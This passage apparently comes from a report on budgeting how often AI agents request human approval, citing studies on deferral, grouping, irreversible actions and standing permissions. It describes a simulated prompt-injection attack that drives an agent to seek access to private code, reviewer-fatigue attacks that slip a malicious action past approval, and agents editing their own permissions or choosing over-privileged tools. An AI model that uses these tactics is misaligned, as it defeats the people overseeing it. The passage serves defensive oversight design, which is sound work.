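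*Queue & AI* (2026) shows how to account for the delay that each review causes to other work. When the reviewer is busy, a draft then has to look riskier before it is worth checking. A rising threshold avoids the sudden change that a fixed limit creates after the last allowed request, but it does not guarantee that the reviewer will get a manageable number of requests.

### When the budget runs out

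If a risky action comes up after the last request, the software should not permit it just because the reviewer is busy. In the test of capped questions, the agents carried on with what they already knew, which is reasonable when the missing information is a shopper's preferred size. For an action that needs approval, the software can do one of three things:

- Defer it and let the agent do other work, for example by leaving an email in the drafts folder.
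- Group it with other waiting actions into one request for the person to review later.
- Stop the task and tell the user which action is waiting.

In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) proposed a system in which an agent starts with few permissions and uses a budget that refills over time to get temporary extra ones. When the budget is empty, the agent loses all the extra permissions, and the system groups the requests that the budget could not cover into one request for the owner.

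In an illustrative simulation, an attacker's hidden instruction leads an agent to request access to one private code collection after another. The agent gains access to eight, but doesn't have enough of its budget left for a ninth. The owner then sees a single request for 22 private collections, during a task that was only supposed to summarise public reports. The pattern is much easier to notice in one request than in 22. The budget limits only how much private code the agent can hold and for how long. A separate rule, which never allows an agent to combine private data, untrusted text and a way to publish, prevents it from publishing the code.

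Grouping has a drawback when the limit counts messages, because the agent can put more into each one. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues found that their agents' messages contained about two questions on average. With a limit of one message, the agents still obtained 1.7 pieces of information per session, compared with 2.1 without a limit. Grouping saves the customer some interruptions, but in a grouped safety request, a person could miss one dangerous action among 20 harmless ones. The person should be able to refuse each item separately, and the limit should reflect how long the whole request takes to read.

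An organisation with several reviewers has more options. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

### Actions that always need approval

Some actions, most clearly irreversible ones, should require approval even when the session's prompt budget is used up. Parkinson and colleagues would either forbid irreversible actions or require approval every time, because an agent can disclose secrets in seconds and limiting how long it holds a permission would not prevent that.

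Changes to the agent's own permissions also belong in this group, because an agent that can edit its own list of allowed commands could remove the need for approval altogether. Microsoft made the same kind of exception in 2009 for changes to the UAC setting.

These requests do not use up the budget, but they still take the reviewer's attention, so they count towards k in the formula. If they arrive 30 times a day, a limit of five on everything else will achieve little. Anthropic classified 0.8 percent of actions in its sample as irreversible, which would mean two or three in a session of 300 actions. A reviewer could manage that many if developers define the exemption narrowly.

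Agreeing on the definition may be difficult, even with written rules. In the test of capped questions, an AI model classified messages as either required by the company's rules or optional. Its labels matched human labels 91 percent of the time, about as often as two people's labels matched each other.

### Counting per person and per day

Microsoft's threshold of two prompts per session applied to one person at one computer. A person can now run many agents at once, and each may have its own session. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day. If 20 agents each sent two requests, every agent would stay within a limit of two, but their user would get 40. A single agent may also run for days, and restarting it should not reset its request count.

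The limit should therefore apply to the person who answers the requests. Parkinson and colleagues count a helper agent's requests against the budget of the agent that started it, so an agent cannot gain more requests by splitting its work. A day is a natural period for the limit if attention recovers overnight, as Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues assumed in their model. The medical data suggest adding a limit over a shorter period too, since the number of reminders in a single visit mattered more than the number of patients in a year. This second limit would also prevent a person from receiving the whole day's requests in ten minutes.

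Ranking each action separately can also miss a danger that many actions create together. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) simulated 50 purchasing agents for a company willing to risk $250,000 a day. Each agent could place orders of up to $50,000. A price alert led many of them to buy at once. Every order passed the checks on individual purchases, but the company's losses averaged 2.4 times its limit. If a prompt budget ranked such orders one by one, each might also seem too ordinary to need a prompt.

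Mohammadi and Bindschaedler propose budgeting the expected loss instead of the number of requests. The software estimates how much of each purchase the company could not recover and subtracts it from a balance that all the agents share. When an order would overdraw the balance, the software refuses it or asks someone with authority to approve an exception. In 300 simulated runs, the company never exceeded its limit, but the agents could place only 14 percent of the orders prompted by the alert, and later orders had to wait for a new budget.

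Under a fixed limit, people also review a smaller share of the work as agents do more. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) analyses a limit on total review time, such as 100 hours a week for an institution's examiners. If submissions keep growing at a steady rate, the share that people review must fall towards zero to keep the backlog bounded. For the same reason, a person who answers ten requests a day reviews 1 percent of an agent's actions if it takes 1,000 a day, but 0.1 percent if it takes 10,000.

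If prompts are limited, sandboxes and automated reviewers have to provide most of the protection. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents, found that an AI reviewer was often the only alternative to asking the user. Users may have little or no control over how that reviewer decides.

### Handling bursts

Permission requests probably come in bursts, as UAC prompts did. An agent setting up a new project may need to install software, open network connections and use several passwords within a few minutes, then need no more permissions for hours. Under a fixed limit, it could use up the day's prompts before the main work began.

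Developers should therefore deal with bursts of requests first. One request could describe the whole set-up and list the programs, websites and passwords involved. The software would then have to restrict the agent to that list and end the permission when the set-up is complete. Replacing a burst of six requests with one spares the person five interruptions and lets them judge the whole job.

A budget that refills can also help. In the worked example by Parkinson and colleagues, the budget gains five units a minute up to a maximum of 600, so an agent that has made few requests can later make many in a short time. Repeated requests raise the number of units that later ones use, and this increase halves every 30 minutes. A rapid series of malicious requests therefore uses up the budget quickly, but so does an ordinary set-up unless the agent groups its requests.

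### Objections to a fixed limit

The figure of two prompts per session arguably reflects what annoyed desktop users in 2009, and does not show how many agent actions a person can judge well. The design does not depend on that figure, though, and an organisation could measure how well its own reviewers judge requests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends inserting known bad actions among the real requests and recording how many the reviewers catch.

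Doing this at several randomly assigned request levels would estimate r(k). Detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80 to 30 percent would take about 15 planted requests at each level, assuming independent answers. Detecting a fall from 80 to 70 percent would take about 300 at each level, which is practical for a company with many reviewers but not for one person.

A limit may also hold back a request that the user needed to see. If risky actions wait once the limit is reached, the harm is usually delay, which can still be serious when an agent is repairing a failed server or trying to meet a deadline. People whose agents get stuck every afternoon may raise the limit or turn it off. They could instead choose to let a few more requests through, knowing that the day's limit has passed.

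Poor risk estimates are harder to guard against. In the customer records example, the five riskiest actions carry 60 percent of the expected loss, while five chosen at random would carry 12.5 percent on average. Asking less becomes worthwhile at 37.5 percent, so the software's ranking has to achieve more than half of the possible improvement over a random choice. To catch every dangerous action in the set, Turan's scoring system had to ask about practically all of the harmless ones too.

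People may not agree on how to rank actions by risk either. Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions while playing three reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. Real reviewers might agree more or less than these did, but a user and a developer can reasonably differ about how risky an action is.

Mistakes in the ranking can also go unnoticed. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies systems that find out whether the AI was right only in the cases they pass to an expert. If the software never asks about a certain kind of action, the reviewer can't correct it on that kind. Using some of the prompts for randomly chosen actions would help, but bad actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is bad, a person who checks one random action a day will come across a bad one about every three years. Random checks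 are therefore useful mainly to a developer who can combine results from many users.

An attacker could use up the session's prompts with needless requests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear reviewers out. Turan simulated an attack that placed a malicious action after a series of harmless ones. When the system requested approval for 88 percent of routine actions, 50 harmless actions were enough to get the malicious one approved 40 percent of the time. When it requested approval for 26 percent, the attack did not work until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

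A strict budget prevents the attacker from tiring the reviewer in this way, but lets the attacker block the agent's work by using up the budget. Parkinson and colleagues regard that as a loss of service rather than a safety failure, because the agent ends up with fewer permissions. Separate budgets for separate tasks limit the damage. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's simulation, giving each group of agents its own share raised the work an innocent group could complete during an attack from 48 to 89 percent.

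The last objection concerns standing permissions, which let an agent repeat an action without asking. A low limit on requests makes them more attractive, since each one leaves more requests for other actions. But Microsoft refused to let Windows 7 users exempt programs of their choosing because it wanted developers to keep reducing their programs' need for administrator rights. If an agent always asked for more access than it needed, its users would likewise stop seeing those requests once they had chosen "always allow", and its developer would have less reason to improve it.

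In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "always allow" simply to get rid of prompts. Salerno and colleagues warned developers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence that a user wants future requests approved automatically. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" permissions widen what the agent may do without the user noticing.

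Developers can make standing permissions narrower. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* limited each permission to a specific boundary, whereas the ordinary version allowed every use of the same tool. Developers can also require a long record of approvals before granting a standing permission. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) calculates how many approvals a type of action would need on average before it could run without one, if a single refusal reset the count. It would take 202 for changes to documentation and 965 for changes to a program's core business logic. At five requests a day, all for one type of action, that is about 40 days for the first and more than six months for the second. A strict limit on prompts therefore makes it slower to gather the evidence that would justify asking less often.

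Parkinson and colleagues propose that the owner regularly review the agent's permissions, adding those it often needs and removing those it no longer uses. They would also show the agent the price of each permission before it chooses how to do a task. In a test they cite, which covered 544 situations, 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with more rights than necessary more than 30 percent of the time. If agents responded to the prices, they would have a reason to choose the more limited tool, and developers whose agents kept exhausting their budgets would have a reason to fix them. The researchers have not yet tested whether agents respond to the prices.
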